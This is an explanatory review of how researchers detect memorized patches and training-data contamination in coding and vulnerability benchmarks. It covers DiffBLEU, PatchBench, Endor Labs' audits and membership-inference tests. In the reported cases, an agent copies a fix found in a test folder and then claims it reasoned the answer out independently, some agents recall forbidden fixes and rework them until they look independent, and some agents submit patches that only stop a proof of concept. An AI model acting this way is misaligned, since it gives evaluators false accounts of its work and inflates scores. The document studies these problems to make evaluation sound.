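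The bugs in OpenAI's audit are ordinary ones, not security flaws. They also come from heavily copied projects and a famous benchmark, so models may recall the patch for an obscure CVE much less often. The audit shows that recall happens but not how often, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many tasks produced strong evidence. The same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI now recommends, found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

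Another case links recall to the score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and said it was introduced in Django 4.1 or 4.2. The correct version was 4.1.

### Three checks that found nothing

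Negative results need the same scrutiny. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested whether agents can tell which warnings from automatic code scanners are false alarms. Most of their test cases came from the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them vulnerable. The models might have learned the labels in training, so Xiong and Zhang ran three checks.

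In the first test, each model saw only a file name, such as BenchmarkTest00171, and had to say whether the program was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%. This is good evidence that the models had not memorized a list of file names and labels. A model that had memorized a tenth of the labels and guessed the rest would score about 55%, and over all 2,740 programs that would be clearly distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing alone.

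The check can't rule out that seeing the code triggers recall of the answer, and the agents in the main experiment did see the code. The best score, 51.6%, is also the share of programs that are vulnerable, so a model could get it by answering "vulnerable" every time, without recalling anything.

For the second check, Xiong and Zhang searched 15,636 agent transcripts for phrases such as "training data", "memorized" and "I've seen this before", and found no admission of prior exposure. This rules out little more than open admissions, because a model can use a remembered fact without saying where it came from. GPT-5.2's remark about `edit_only` contains none of those phrases, so a search for them would have missed it. The search could also miss a model that names the CVE of the code it is given.

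For the third check, Xiong and Zhang chose five C and C++ projects with security fixes dated 10–12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff. They ran a scanner on the versions just before those fixes and sampled 50 of its warnings. Two raters labelled 22 as false alarms and 28 as real. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 found 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real problem. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false alarms it found with the share of its dismissals that were right, was 95.5%.

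The model can't have memorized these labels, because they didn't exist until the raters wrote them. The same model without an agent's tools found only 8 of the 22 false alarms, and removing the agent's ability to move between files cut its accuracy from 96% to 44%. Both results are consistent with a system that needs to read the code. The projects are older than the cutoff, though, so the model may well have known much of the code around each warning. The high score on 50 new warnings in C and C++ shows that this agent can do the task without remembered labels, but it doesn't settle whether memory raised the scores on the public Java programs.

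### Why a hit counts for more than a miss

The invented image library shows why positive and negative results differ so much in weight. Suppose that a model which has memorized the patch writes 1187 in 30% of samples, and one that hasn't writes it in 1%. Before the probe, the tester thinks the two possibilities equally likely. After one sample that hits, the probability of memorization is

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.01}\approx 97\%.$$

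After one sample that misses, it is

$$\frac{0.70}{0.70+0.99}\approx 41\%,$$

which is hardly lower than the 50% the tester started with. More samples help, because a model that recalls the number 30% of the time would almost never miss 20 times in a row. But the 30% belongs to one particular cue. With a worse cue the rate may be close to zero, and then even a thousand misses would say almost nothing about what the model has stored.

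A model may also miss because it declines to recite source code or write an exploit, or because it paraphrases where the tester wanted exact text. OpenAI's successful probes are worded oddly for this reason. GPT-5 presented one request as a "memory game" with bonus points for the exact change, and began two of the replies with a promise to be precise about the wording. For a benchmark built on CVEs, a fair probe would also give the model the source files that the agents receive.

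Even a clear hit proves only that the model can produce the text when given that cue, not that it drew on the text while taking the test. To find out whether it did, researchers have to examine the patches that agents submitted.

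## Detecting copied security patches in the work of coding agents

The simplest check for copying is to compare the text of an agent's patch with that of the developer patch. SWE-bench (2025) did this for the submissions to its bug-fixing leaderboards, each of which is one agent's full set of patches. Its script removes comments, ignores files that the developers did not edit, and counts a match only if the agent's patch contains every block of the developers' changes verbatim. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of patches matched, and only one submission exceeded 13%.

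The exception had a match rate of 78.7%, but its file held 2,236 patches for a test with only 500 tasks. Only 16 of the 500 patches that counted matched, and the extra patches were probably developer patches that somebody had uploaded by mistake. A high match rate is a reason to investigate, but it may be the result of a clerical error.

Exact matching misses a copied patch if the agent has renamed one variable. *PatchBench* explains the problems with looser scores, which count shared words or tokens. These scores treat an added line and a removed line as similar even though the two edits have opposite effects. A reworded error message can also make two equivalent patches look different. The effect of a changed line depends on the code around it, but if whole files were compared, thousands of unchanged lines would outweigh the change.

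One of the paper's examples is a bug in OpenEXR, an image-format library. The developers added a bounds check that prints an error. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added the same check in the same place with the same return value, but also wrote a new comment, worded the error message slightly differently and changed a loop elsewhere.

### How DiffBLEU works

The PatchBench team designed a similarity score, DiffBLEU, to see past such differences. It combines four scores, each between 0 and 1:

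$$0.3\,B(\Delta_r,\Delta_c)+0.3\,B_w(\Delta_r,\Delta_c)+0.2\,M_{\text{syntax}}(C_r,C_c)+0.2\,M_{\text{flow}}(C_r,C_c)$$

Here $\Delta$ is a patch and $C$ is the code around it. The label $r$ marks the developers' version and $c$ marks the agent's. $B$ is BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many of the agent's short token sequences also occur in the developers' patch. $B_w$ does the same but gives more weight to keywords such as `if`. $M_{\text{syntax}}$ is the share of fragments of the agent's syntax tree that match the developers' tree. $M_{\text{flow}}$ compares data flow, the links between where a program sets a variable and where it uses it.

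Before calculating BLEU, the software marks each token as added or removed, deletes comments, and replaces literals such as numbers and quoted strings with placeholders. The two context scores use only the nearby code that controls the changed lines or supplies their variables. The team counts a patch as memorized if its total score exceeds 0.75.

Take the invented image library from the previous section, whose developers added `if (ntiles > 1187) return -1;`. Suppose an agent adds `if (ntiles > 4096) return 0;` in the same place. With placeholders for the numbers and the minus sign as a separate token, the developers' line has ten tokens and the agent's has nine. All nine of the agent's tokens occur in the developers' line, as do seven of its eight pairs, five of its seven triples and four of its six runs of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these shares and applies a penalty because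 the agent's line is shorter:

$$B=e^{1-10/9}\left(\tfrac{9}{9}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.895\times 0.803\approx 0.72$$

Every keyword matches, so let $B_w$ be 0.72 as well. If the surrounding code scores 0.9 for syntax and 1.0 for data flow, the total is

$$0.3\times0.72+0.3\times0.72+0.2\times0.9+0.2\times1.0\approx 0.81.$$

DiffBLEU would therefore count this patch as memorized, although the agent chose a different limit and return value. If the agent had written 1187, which would almost certainly have come from memory, the patch's score would be no higher. The placeholders help DiffBLEU match reworded copies, but they also discard the arbitrary details that best show where a patch came from.

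### What the threshold was tested against

The team chose the 0.75 threshold using ARVO, a collection of reproducible C and C++ vulnerabilities. Kimi K2.6 wrote patches for 100 of them, and three security researchers decided by majority whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers' patch in control flow, variables and statements, and error handling. The team set the threshold using these patches and tested it on a second random sample of 100.

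On the second sample, DiffBLEU separated similar from dissimilar patches better than exact matching and several general text measures. It flagged no patch that the researchers considered dissimilar, and they considered 1.1% of the unflagged patches similar. In a sample of 100 patches, 1.1% must be one miss among roughly 90 unflagged patches, which leaves only about ten flagged ones. Ten correct flags are too few to rule out that about a quarter of DiffBLEU's flags would be false alarms in a larger sample.

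The labels are a bigger limitation than the sample size. The researchers judged only whether two patches were alike, which can be true even when two programmers write the same repair independently. The validation therefore supports using DiffBLEU to detect similar patches, but it provides no evidence on how many of them come from memory.

### A quarter of the patches

The PatchBench team then applied DiffBLEU to a 300-task version of *SEC-bench* (2025), a benchmark of real C and C++ vulnerabilities, to find out whether memorization explained agents' high scores. In the original tests on 200 CVEs, the best agent patched 34.0%. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol now passes 97.3% of the 300 tasks.

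Three models wrote patches in two settings. When a model worked alone, it received the crash report and the function or structure that the developers had changed, and it could neither browse the project nor run anything. As an agent, it had the whole repository, the PoC, and commands to compile and test its work. The study, published in September 2026, gives these shares of patches above 0.75:

| Model | Alone | As an agent |
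|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

The team hypothesizes that agent software supplies better code context, which draws out more memorized text. This is plausible because what a model can recall depends heavily on the text it is given.

### Recall or convergence

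The increase could also have come about without recall. If a program overruns a buffer because a length check is missing, the obvious repair is to compare the length with the buffer's size and return an error. There are only a few ways to write that, and fewer still that follow the project's error codes and naming habits, which an agent can look up in neighbouring functions. An agent can also run the PoC and discard attempts that fail, whereas a model working alone gets one attempt. Two working patches probably resemble each other more than a working patch resembles a broken one, so agents would come closer to the developer patch just by producing more patches that work. The study doesn't report how many of the standalone models' patches worked.

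The standalone models had one advantage, since the team had shown them the code that needed changing. But the agents could often find that code from the crash report. Every agent's report included the crash stack, the list of functions active when the program crashed, and for 208 of the 300 tasks the developers' fix was in one of those functions.

The agents may also have looked up the fix. The team disabled web search for the runs on its own new benchmark, but doesn't mention doing so in its description of the SEC-bench study.

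Testing a model on bugs fixed after its knowledge cutoff would help separate recall from convergence. The model could not have memorized those fixes, so the share of its patches above 0.75 would be the base rate for convergence. PatchBench does not report this measurement. Its discussion says that the study was meant to raise awareness of the problem and that it does not identify memorized training data.

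The estimated share of recalled patches depends heavily on the base rate, the unknown share of patches that would exceed the threshold without any help from memory. On average, 24.7% of the agents' patches exceeded it. After the previous section's correction for guessing, the estimated share of recalled patches is about 21% if the base rate is 5%, 16% if it is 10%, and 6% if it is 20%.

The 6.7% from SWE-bench can't be used as the base rate. Its script counts only identical lines, so it would miss most of the patches that are similar by DiffBLEU. OpenAI also showed that models have partly memorized the benchmark its tasks come from, so some of the 6.7% may be recall.

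The share of similar patches also doesn't measure score inflation, because an agent may recall a patch for a bug it could have fixed anyway. Even if a grader failed Codex on every flagged patch, Codex would pass at least 75.3% of the SEC-bench tasks. Memory could help with some of those tasks too, for instance by making it easier to identify the faulty function.

### Moving old bugs into new code

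PatchBench contains 213 tasks from 32 projects, built from old vulnerabilities that the team altered so that a memorized patch would no longer fit. The team first selected vulnerabilities that the developers had fixed outside the crash stack. It also required that, of all the functions active either when the program first reached the faulty code or when it crashed, no more than half were active at both points. In these cases the crash is usually a late symptom of an earlier mistake, and an agent can't find the cause just by reading the crash report.

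The team then transplanted each bug by reversing the developer patch, which reintroduces the flaw, and searching the project's history for the newest version where the reversed patch still worked. In that version, the program had to compile, the PoC had to cause the same error, and the original patch had to fix it.

At that point a memorized patch could still solve the task, so the team also mutated the code around the flaw. It renamed variables, rewrote loops, swapped blocks and operands, and inserted distracting code. For each block of the developer patch, it added a further random change, such as moving a condition into a new function, and fixed by hand anything these changes broke. These mutations were meant to make copying impossible, though mutation can also be used to test for memorization. Finally, the team wrote a reference patch for each task, leaving out parts of the developer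 patch unrelated to the vulnerability.

On the new tasks, the share of patches with a similarity score above 0.75 was 0.0% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.4% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures don't establish that nearly all the similarity on SEC-bench was recall. They may understate how often agents would produce similar patches without recall, because the new tasks make independent matches less likely as well as copying. About 40% of the patches scored zero, which the team attributes to agents editing a different place from the reference patch. That is likely when the cause of a bug is far from the crash. A comparison with the same 213 bugs before mutation would be fairer, but the paper doesn't report one.

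The scores are more informative than the similarity figures. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original PoC in 97.2% of the new tasks, nearly matching its 97.3% on SEC-bench. If it had depended on reciting old patches, its score should have fallen on the new tasks, where those patches no longer work. So Codex seems to rarely need a memorized patch to stop a crash.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The new tasks are different bugs, chosen for the distance between cause and crash, so they may be easier or harder than SEC-bench's for reasons unrelated to memorization. Both scores are also close to the maximum, so a small effect of memorization would be hard to see. Stopping a single PoC may be too easy a test. On the 92 SEC-bench tasks that developers had fixed outside the crash stack, 64% of Codex's patches edited a function on the stack instead and still passed.

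Some memorized information also remains useful after the mutations. The agent still gets the project's name and a crash report, so a model might recall what kind of mistake the developers once made there and fix it in the new code.

### The 1.83-fold inflation

PatchBench reports that testing patches only against the original PoC inflates success rates 1.83-fold on average. This figure comes from applying a weak test and a strict one to the same patches on the same 213 tasks, so it does not measure memorization.

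For the strict test, the team used fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Some inputs triggered the same flaw in new ways, and a valid patch had to stop all of them. For harmless inputs, the patched program had to produce the same output as the reference version. The patched program also had to pass the project's own tests.

| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Passes the strict test |
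|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% |

Dividing 83.1 by 45.3 gives 1.83. Of the 81 Codex patches that passed the weak test but failed the strict one, 41 were incomplete checks near where the program crashed. Another agent stopped an overflow in nDPI, a network-analysis library, by deleting a whole block of code that extracted data about encrypted connections.

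In one SEC-bench task, an agent's patch stopped the proof of concept from working without fixing the underlying flaw. The task was based on CVE-2022-1276, a bug in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. The compiler used a wrong constant when deciding whether to pack a function's arguments into an array, and the program crashed later when another component expected the array. The developers corrected the compiler, but the agent only added a type check at the point of the crash, which left the compiler producing faulty code. If the model had memorized the developers' patch, it didn't use it here.

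The strict test would measure the effect of memory better, since scores under it are far below the maximum. But the paper gives strict scores only for the new tasks, so there is no strict SEC-bench score to compare with Codex's 59.2%.

### Comments and CVE numbers

DiffBLEU deletes comments, but another audit treats them as some of its best evidence. Endor Labs, which sells software-security products, runs a leaderboard called the Agent Security League. It is built on SusVibes, an academic benchmark of 200 tasks covering 77 classes of vulnerability. In each task, an agent must write code that is missing from a real Python project. The missing code was once part of a security fix, but the prompt says only to follow good security practice. The functional score counts solutions that work, and the security score counts those that also pass hidden tests for the old vulnerability. In slides on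 SusVibes, Zhao reports that the agent with the best functional score wrote working code for 57% of tasks and secure code for only 11.8%.

Endor Labs' prompt forbids agents from looking for the original fix in the project's history or on the web. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, June 2026) describes patches containing text that these agents could not have derived from the task. One patch, for the content-management system Plone, reproduced an 18-word comment explaining that users can control which file types a browser may display and which it must download. If a programmer who had not seen the comment had an even chance of choosing each word, they would write the same comment about once in 260,000 attempts. Other patches repeated comments hundreds of characters long or cited CVE numbers that were not in the prompt.

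Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 left more such traces, which Compagna (2026) lists in *Claude Fable 5*:

- For NumPy, a numerical library, it wrote 34 lines identical to the original after reading a single file.
- For python-rsa, an encryption library, it cited CVE-2020-13757 in a comment, though the number appeared nowhere in the task or the code.
- For httplib2, it rewrote a method of about 290 lines at 97% similarity, with the original comments about CWE-75 and CWE-93.
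- For Jinja, a template system, it included the developers' notes on which releases had changed the function.

*Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the same model even copied a typo from a developer patch when run in the Cursor coding tool.

The CVE number shows that the model recognised the vulnerability, but it could have learned the number from an advisory without ever seeing the patch. A copied comment or typo is stronger evidence that the model was reproducing the code, though it may have memorised the source file rather than the security fix. One of the NumPy comments, for example, describes an old quirk of the function unrelated to security. Because the tasks remove whole functions, a model can recite a lot of code that the fix didn't change.

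A verbatim comment doesn't prove recall if the agent could have read it during the test. In a task from Mako, another template system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found a repaired copy of the library in a test folder, printed the relevant function and copied it character for character, including the comment. It then wrote that the copy confirmed an implementation it had "reasoned out independently", but its log contains no earlier draft. The patch alone would look like strong evidence of memorization, so an auditor also has to read the log to distinguish copying from recall.

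### What the audit did to the scores

Endor Labs confirmed 182 cases of what it calls cheating and attributed 137 of them to recall. Six were copied from the working folder, and most of the rest came from the project history or the web. "Cheating" is an odd word for recall, as Compagna partly concedes, because programmers often reuse what they remember. Still, excluding recalled answers makes sense in a test of reasoning about unfamiliar code.

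In the re-scoring, the security score of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 fell from 23.5% to 14.5%, and its functional score fell from 80.7% to 73.7%. The nine-point fall in security does not measure recall alone, because the re-scoring also removed solutions copied from the working folder and corrected errors in the tests. In a task from the image library Pillow, for example, the old method awarded a security pass even though the one relevant security test had failed. The corrections could also raise scores, as they did for Codex with GPT-5.4, which gained 4.5 points.

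A later post, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), isolates the effect by giving each score with the memorized solutions kept and removed. The percentages fit a total of 179 tasks, after the exclusion of some whose tests were unreasonably strict, and the counts below follow from that:

| Model in Claude Code | Memorized solutions kept | Removed | Security passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
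| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% | 25 of 83 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 31.8% | 19.6% | 22 of 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% | 7 of 74 |

The "Removed" scores treat every recalled solution as a failure. Opus 5 would surely have solved some of those 25 tasks without recalling a solution, so the confirmed cases added at most 14 points to its score. Any cases the audit missed would add to that.

Endor Labs may have missed some copied patches in the earlier runs, because a model can unintentionally disguise a copy. In a pattern Compagna calls "recall-then-diverge", the agent writes memorized code early on, then reworks it until the final patch looks independent. According to a summary of *Best in Class, Novel in Method*, Compagna's post on Opus 5, the pattern was exposed by an overly strict test for the web library aiohttp. The test required a very specific error message, so an agent that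 passed it had probably seen the original fix. Endor Labs now also checks how closely each draft resembled the known fix and whether distinctive strings appeared before the agent could have read them. Of the 17 confirmed cases for Fable 5.1, 12 followed the recall-then-diverge pattern. Methods that examine only the submitted patch, such as DiffBLEU, can miss these cases.

Recall hasn't faded with newer models. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that Endor Labs removed 63 solutions by Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, that it judged to be recalled. The model's median time per task was 1.9 minutes, compared with 7.2 for Fable 5.1. Reciting code is quicker than working it out, though a faster model would also explain part of the difference.

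### Two verdicts on the same agent

DiffBLEU counted 22.0% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol as memorized. *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Endor Labs found no confirmed recall when it tested the same combination on its Python tasks.

In the audit, software first flags a patch if it is at least 90% similar to the developers' patch, if it contains at least 70% of the security fix, or if the patch or the log shows signs that the agent recalled the fix or looked it up. A language model then reads the log and decides whether the agent could have worked out the answer. For this agent, the software flagged seven patches, and the language model cleared them all.

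One of the seven patches was identical to the developer's. The task, from a user-registration package for Django, required two lines that set up a signing object. The prompt named both attributes, and the rest of the file determined how to fill them in, so there was essentially one way to write the answer. The agent also reproduced the error first and wrote its own test for tampering. DiffBLEU would give an identical patch the maximum score and count it as memorized.

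In another cleared case, from the web framework FastAPI, the agent's patch shared 11 of the 15 lines of the security fix. But the agent's patch treated requests without a declared content type as JSON, a common data format, and the developers had decided not to do that. An agent reciting the fix would probably have got this right.

The two audits therefore differ partly because they assess different things about similar patches. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview follows Endor Labs' approach. A Claude model estimates the probability that a bug fix was memorized, disregarding any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.

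The tasks also differ. Short checks in C leave less room for variation than whole Python functions, and a model may remember one set of projects better than the other. Even so, if DiffBLEU mainly reflected recall, its scores should differ much more between model families than they do. Endor Labs confirmed 28 cases in 200 tasks for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. It found none for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, though a later re-check reported in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) raised that to one. The same two agents score 27.7% and 22.0% on DiffBLEU, so a good part of both scores is probably the similarity that any capable agent would reach on short repairs in C.

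Endor Labs' numbers are uncertain, partly because its posts give no error rate for the language model that makes the final decision. The same re-check lowered the security score of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol from 23.5% to 20.1%, but one confirmed case accounts for only about half a percentage point. Endor Labs doesn't explain the rest of the drop. Codex confines its agents to a working folder, which prevents many kinds of lookup but doesn't affect what the model has memorized. The audit is best at catching a model that reproduces comments and other distinctive text. A model that had memorized which check was missing but wrote its own code for it would probably go undetected, and might well score above 0.75 on DiffBLEU.

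## Membership inference and other statistical tests of exposure

A model may learn something from a text without being able to recite it, and the only sign may be that it assigns the text a slightly higher probability than it otherwise would. Membership inference uses such signs to estimate, from a model's outputs or probabilities, whether a text was in its training data. Unlike completion probes, most of these tests need the probability that the model assigns to each token.

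### Three scores for one line of code

Training raises the probability of the training text, so a model should afterwards find that text more likely than comparable text it has not seen. *PDR* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, calls texts from the training set "members" and describes the simplest score based on this idea. It is equivalent to the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), or loss, which is the sum that training lowers, divided by the number of tokens:

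$$\text{NLL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A low NLL means that the model assigns high probability to the text. Some studies report perplexity instead, which is $e^{\text{NLL}}$ and ranks texts in the same order.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which ignores all but the least likely tokens. The reasoning is that an unseen text usually contains a few very surprising tokens, while training will have made most of those less surprising in a text the model has seen. If $S$ is the set of the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, then

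$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

N-gram accuracy uses only the text the model generates. The tester gives the model the original text up to a starting point, has it generate the next $n$ tokens, and checks whether they match the original exactly. The score is the share of starting points that give a match.

Take the line `if (ntiles > 1187) return -1;` from the invented image library. Suppose that one model saw it in training, another did not, and they give its ten tokens these probabilities:

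| Token | `if` | `(` | `ntiles` | `>` | `1187` | `)` | `return` | `-` | `1` | `;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Not seen | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With natural logarithms, the NLL is 0.32 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. For Min-20%, the two least likely tokens are `ntiles` and `1187` for both models, and the scores are −0.95 and −3.11. The line contains six runs of five tokens, and five of them include `1187`. If both models always write their most likely token, the second can match only the last run, so its 5-gram accuracy is one in six. The first matches all six, provided it gives no other number a higher probability than `1187`.

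All three scores easily separate the two models, but mostly because the line contains an arbitrary number of a kind that few lines of code have. In practice, a tester also has only one of the two models and must decide whether 0.32 is unusually low for this kind of line.

### Why code is hard to test

A model can predict many code tokens from grammar alone, and these dilute a score averaged over all tokens. Min-K% leaves them out by scoring only the least probable tokens, but it tends to select the first appearances of variable names. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, found that these are improbable whether or not the model has seen the code. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (2025) proposes removing tokens determined by syntax before calculating a score.

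To measure how well such tests work on code, Li and colleagues assembled 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half came from public training sets behind the StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder models. The other half came from GitHub code written after 1 January 2024, which is too recent for the training data of the eight models in the study. The study reports AUC, the probability that a random training function looks more familiar than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the averages for Python:

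| Method | What it measures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Average surprise | 0.612 |
| Min-30% | Surprise at the least likely 30% of tokens | 0.608 |
| Zlib | Average surprise, adjusted for how well the text compresses | 0.589 |
| Reference | Difference from a smaller model's score | 0.583 |
| ReCaLL | Change in score when unseen code comes first | 0.796 |

A perplexity threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen functions correctly flagged only 10.6% of the training functions. At these rates, if half the functions in a benchmark were in a model's training data, about a third of the flags would be false alarms.

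ReCaLL may have done better partly by detecting how recent the code was rather than whether the model had seen it. The unseen code placed in front of each function dated from 2024 or later, as did the unseen functions. Li and colleagues suggest that this shared period made the unseen functions easier to predict.

Perplexity may have the same weakness. It worked best on the two CodeLlama models, with an AUC of 0.65, although no public document shows that they trained on either source. The unseen functions also differed in content, since the team chose many of them for their calls to newly introduced programming interfaces. A model could assign those functions higher perplexity even if it had not trained on any of the older ones.

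The tests also depend heavily on variable names. When Li and colleagues replaced the variable names in the training functions with synonyms, the AUC of Min-30% on StarCoder2-7B fell from 0.604 to 0.539. In these tests, a benchmark with renamed variables could look almost unseen even if the model had trained on the original code.

### Comparing the flawed and fixed versions

Vulnerabilities are also harder to test for because a flawed function and its fix share nearly all their tokens. Suppose the invented line is part of a 400-token function, and a model learns only the number 1187 from the patch. If this raises the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.30, the function's average NLL per token falls by $\ln(30)/400$, or less than 0.01. A low NLL for a repaired function therefore shows at most that the model has learned the function, possibly from vulnerable copies.

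Wu and colleagues found that likelihood-based scores were nearly identical before and after a real Astropy fix that replaces the value `1` with the variable `right`.

A better test compares only the parts that differ. If $c$ is the code before the change, the tester calculates

$$D = \log p(\text{fix} \mid c) - \log p(\text{flaw} \mid c).$$

The code before the change now affects the score only as context. If a model gave `right` a probability of 0.6 and `1` a probability of 0.2, $D$ would be $\log 3$, about 1.1, regardless of the function's length. A positive $D$ could still just mean that the fix is more natural code, so the tester also needs pairs where the model has seen neither version.

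Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, made this comparison for 16,899 single-statement bugs in Java projects. They searched an index of The Stack v2 for both versions of each bug, then tested models trained on that dataset. Because the two versions often differ in length, they compared averages and other summaries of the token probabilities instead of the raw totals. The results for StarCoder2-7B were:

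| Version in the training data | Share of all pairs | Fix preferred by perplexity | Fix preferred by least likely token | Fix is the longer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 14% | 62% | 68% | 59% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 44% | 78% | 48% |
| Both | 13% | 51% | 73% | 53% |
| Neither | 67% | 57% | 76% | 54% |

The model assigned lower perplexity to the fix than to the bug in 57% of the pairs it had not seen. That share was 62% when it had seen only the fix and 44% when it had seen only the bug. The effect is in the expected direction but too weak to classify individual bugs, because in around two out of five pairs where the model had seen only one version, it assigned lower perplexity to the other.

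Some of the effect may come from code length rather than memorization. The fixed code was longer than the buggy code more often in the fix-only group than in the bug-only group, and longer code often has lower perplexity because its later tokens are easier to predict.

The score based on the least likely token favoured the fix most often when the model had seen only the bug. This is the opposite of what exposure should cause, so the score is no use for detecting it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues interpret the result as a stable bias towards correct code. The score is also a poor guide to what the models write. In every group they produced the buggy version more often than the fix, especially when they had seen only the bug.

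### The 2024 study of bug benchmarks

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, applied NLL and 5-gram accuracy to the repaired files from five benchmarks of ordinary bugs. For comparison, they collected Java and Python projects from 2024 and tried to filter out any that reused older code. Defects4J, the oldest benchmark, looked the most familiar:

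| Model | NLL, Defects4J | NLL, new Java code | 5-gram accuracy, Defects4J | 5-gram accuracy, new Java code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 82% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.90 | 64% | 50% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 51% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 1.03 | 51% | 41% |

The evidence of memorization is strong for codegen-multi, whose training data runs up to 2022. Given the start of one repaired function, it reproduced the next twelve lines of the solution file exactly, including the comments. The 5-gram score of 48% on new code shows how much of a high score comes from ordinary coding habits.

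Ramos and colleagues found only limited signs of memorization in Llama 3.1, noting that the 70B model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) on GitBug-Java, a newer benchmark, was just 1.27 times its NLL on Defects4J. However, its NLL on the new Java projects was 1.9 times its NLL on Defects4J. Those projects may be less conventional than the famous libraries in Defects4J, so neither ratio establishes how much Llama had memorized.

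In the regression by Ramos and colleagues, each additional trillion training tokens is associated with a negative log-likelihood (NLL) 0.091 higher, and they infer that models with more training data memorize less. But the regression pools different model families, and they themselves describe NLLs as not comparable across families because the models split text into tokens differently. The inference also does not extend to every newer model. In the completion test by Guo and colleagues, most of the buggy lines that GPT-4o wrote for Defects4J were identical to the historical bugs.

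Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired files are so similar to the buggy ones that a model could have a low negative log-likelihood (NLL) on a repaired file after seeing only the buggy version. Their one C++ benchmark is the closest to most vulnerability datasets, but they had no new C++ code to compare it with.

### The case for no advantage on CVEfixes

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, reach the most reassuring conclusion about security data. They define a model's memorization advantage as

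$$\text{ma}(M,x,y) = \left|\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\,\right|,$$

where $x$ is an input from the training data, $y$ is the correct output and $x'$ is a similar input that the model has not seen. For tasks that start from code, they made $x'$ by replacing variable names with random ones.

Their experiments measure something slightly different, which they call sensitivity. They made five increasingly altered versions of each input, asked for three answers to each, and scored them against the reference. Sensitivity is the largest drop in average score from one version to the next. If a model scored 0.90 on the original and then 0.88, 0.35, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.30, its sensitivity would be 0.53. The idea is that a memorized answer disappears suddenly once the input no longer matches, while real understanding degrades gradually.

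The study covers 19 datasets and eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, including StarCoder, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Six of the datasets test vulnerability detection. On CVEfixes, a collection of code before and after CVE fixes, every model's sensitivity was below 0.1. On the other five (VulDetectBench, VulnPatchPairs, Devign, ReVeal and DiverseVul), sensitivity was between 0.4 and 0.8. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models had learned general vulnerability patterns from CVEfixes and were not recalling specific CVEs.

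The measure can't support that conclusion by itself. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would have a sensitivity of zero without having memorized or understood anything. A model could also recognise a well-known function from its error messages, comments or structure, which survive when variables are renamed. Djiré and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model has seen some code so often that small changes to it have little effect on its answers. In that case, low sensitivity would be a sign of heavy exposure.

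High sensitivity is ambiguous too, as they note, because a model may fail on renamed code because it lacks knowledge. The bug-fixing results suggest this matters in practice. Sensitivity was only 0.2–0.4 on Defects4J, which has been public since 2014, but about 0.7 on ConDefects, a newer dataset designed partly to avoid leakage. If sensitivity mainly measured memorization, it should be higher on Defects4J. It seems to depend at least as much on how easily a model fails at a task when the code looks unfamiliar.

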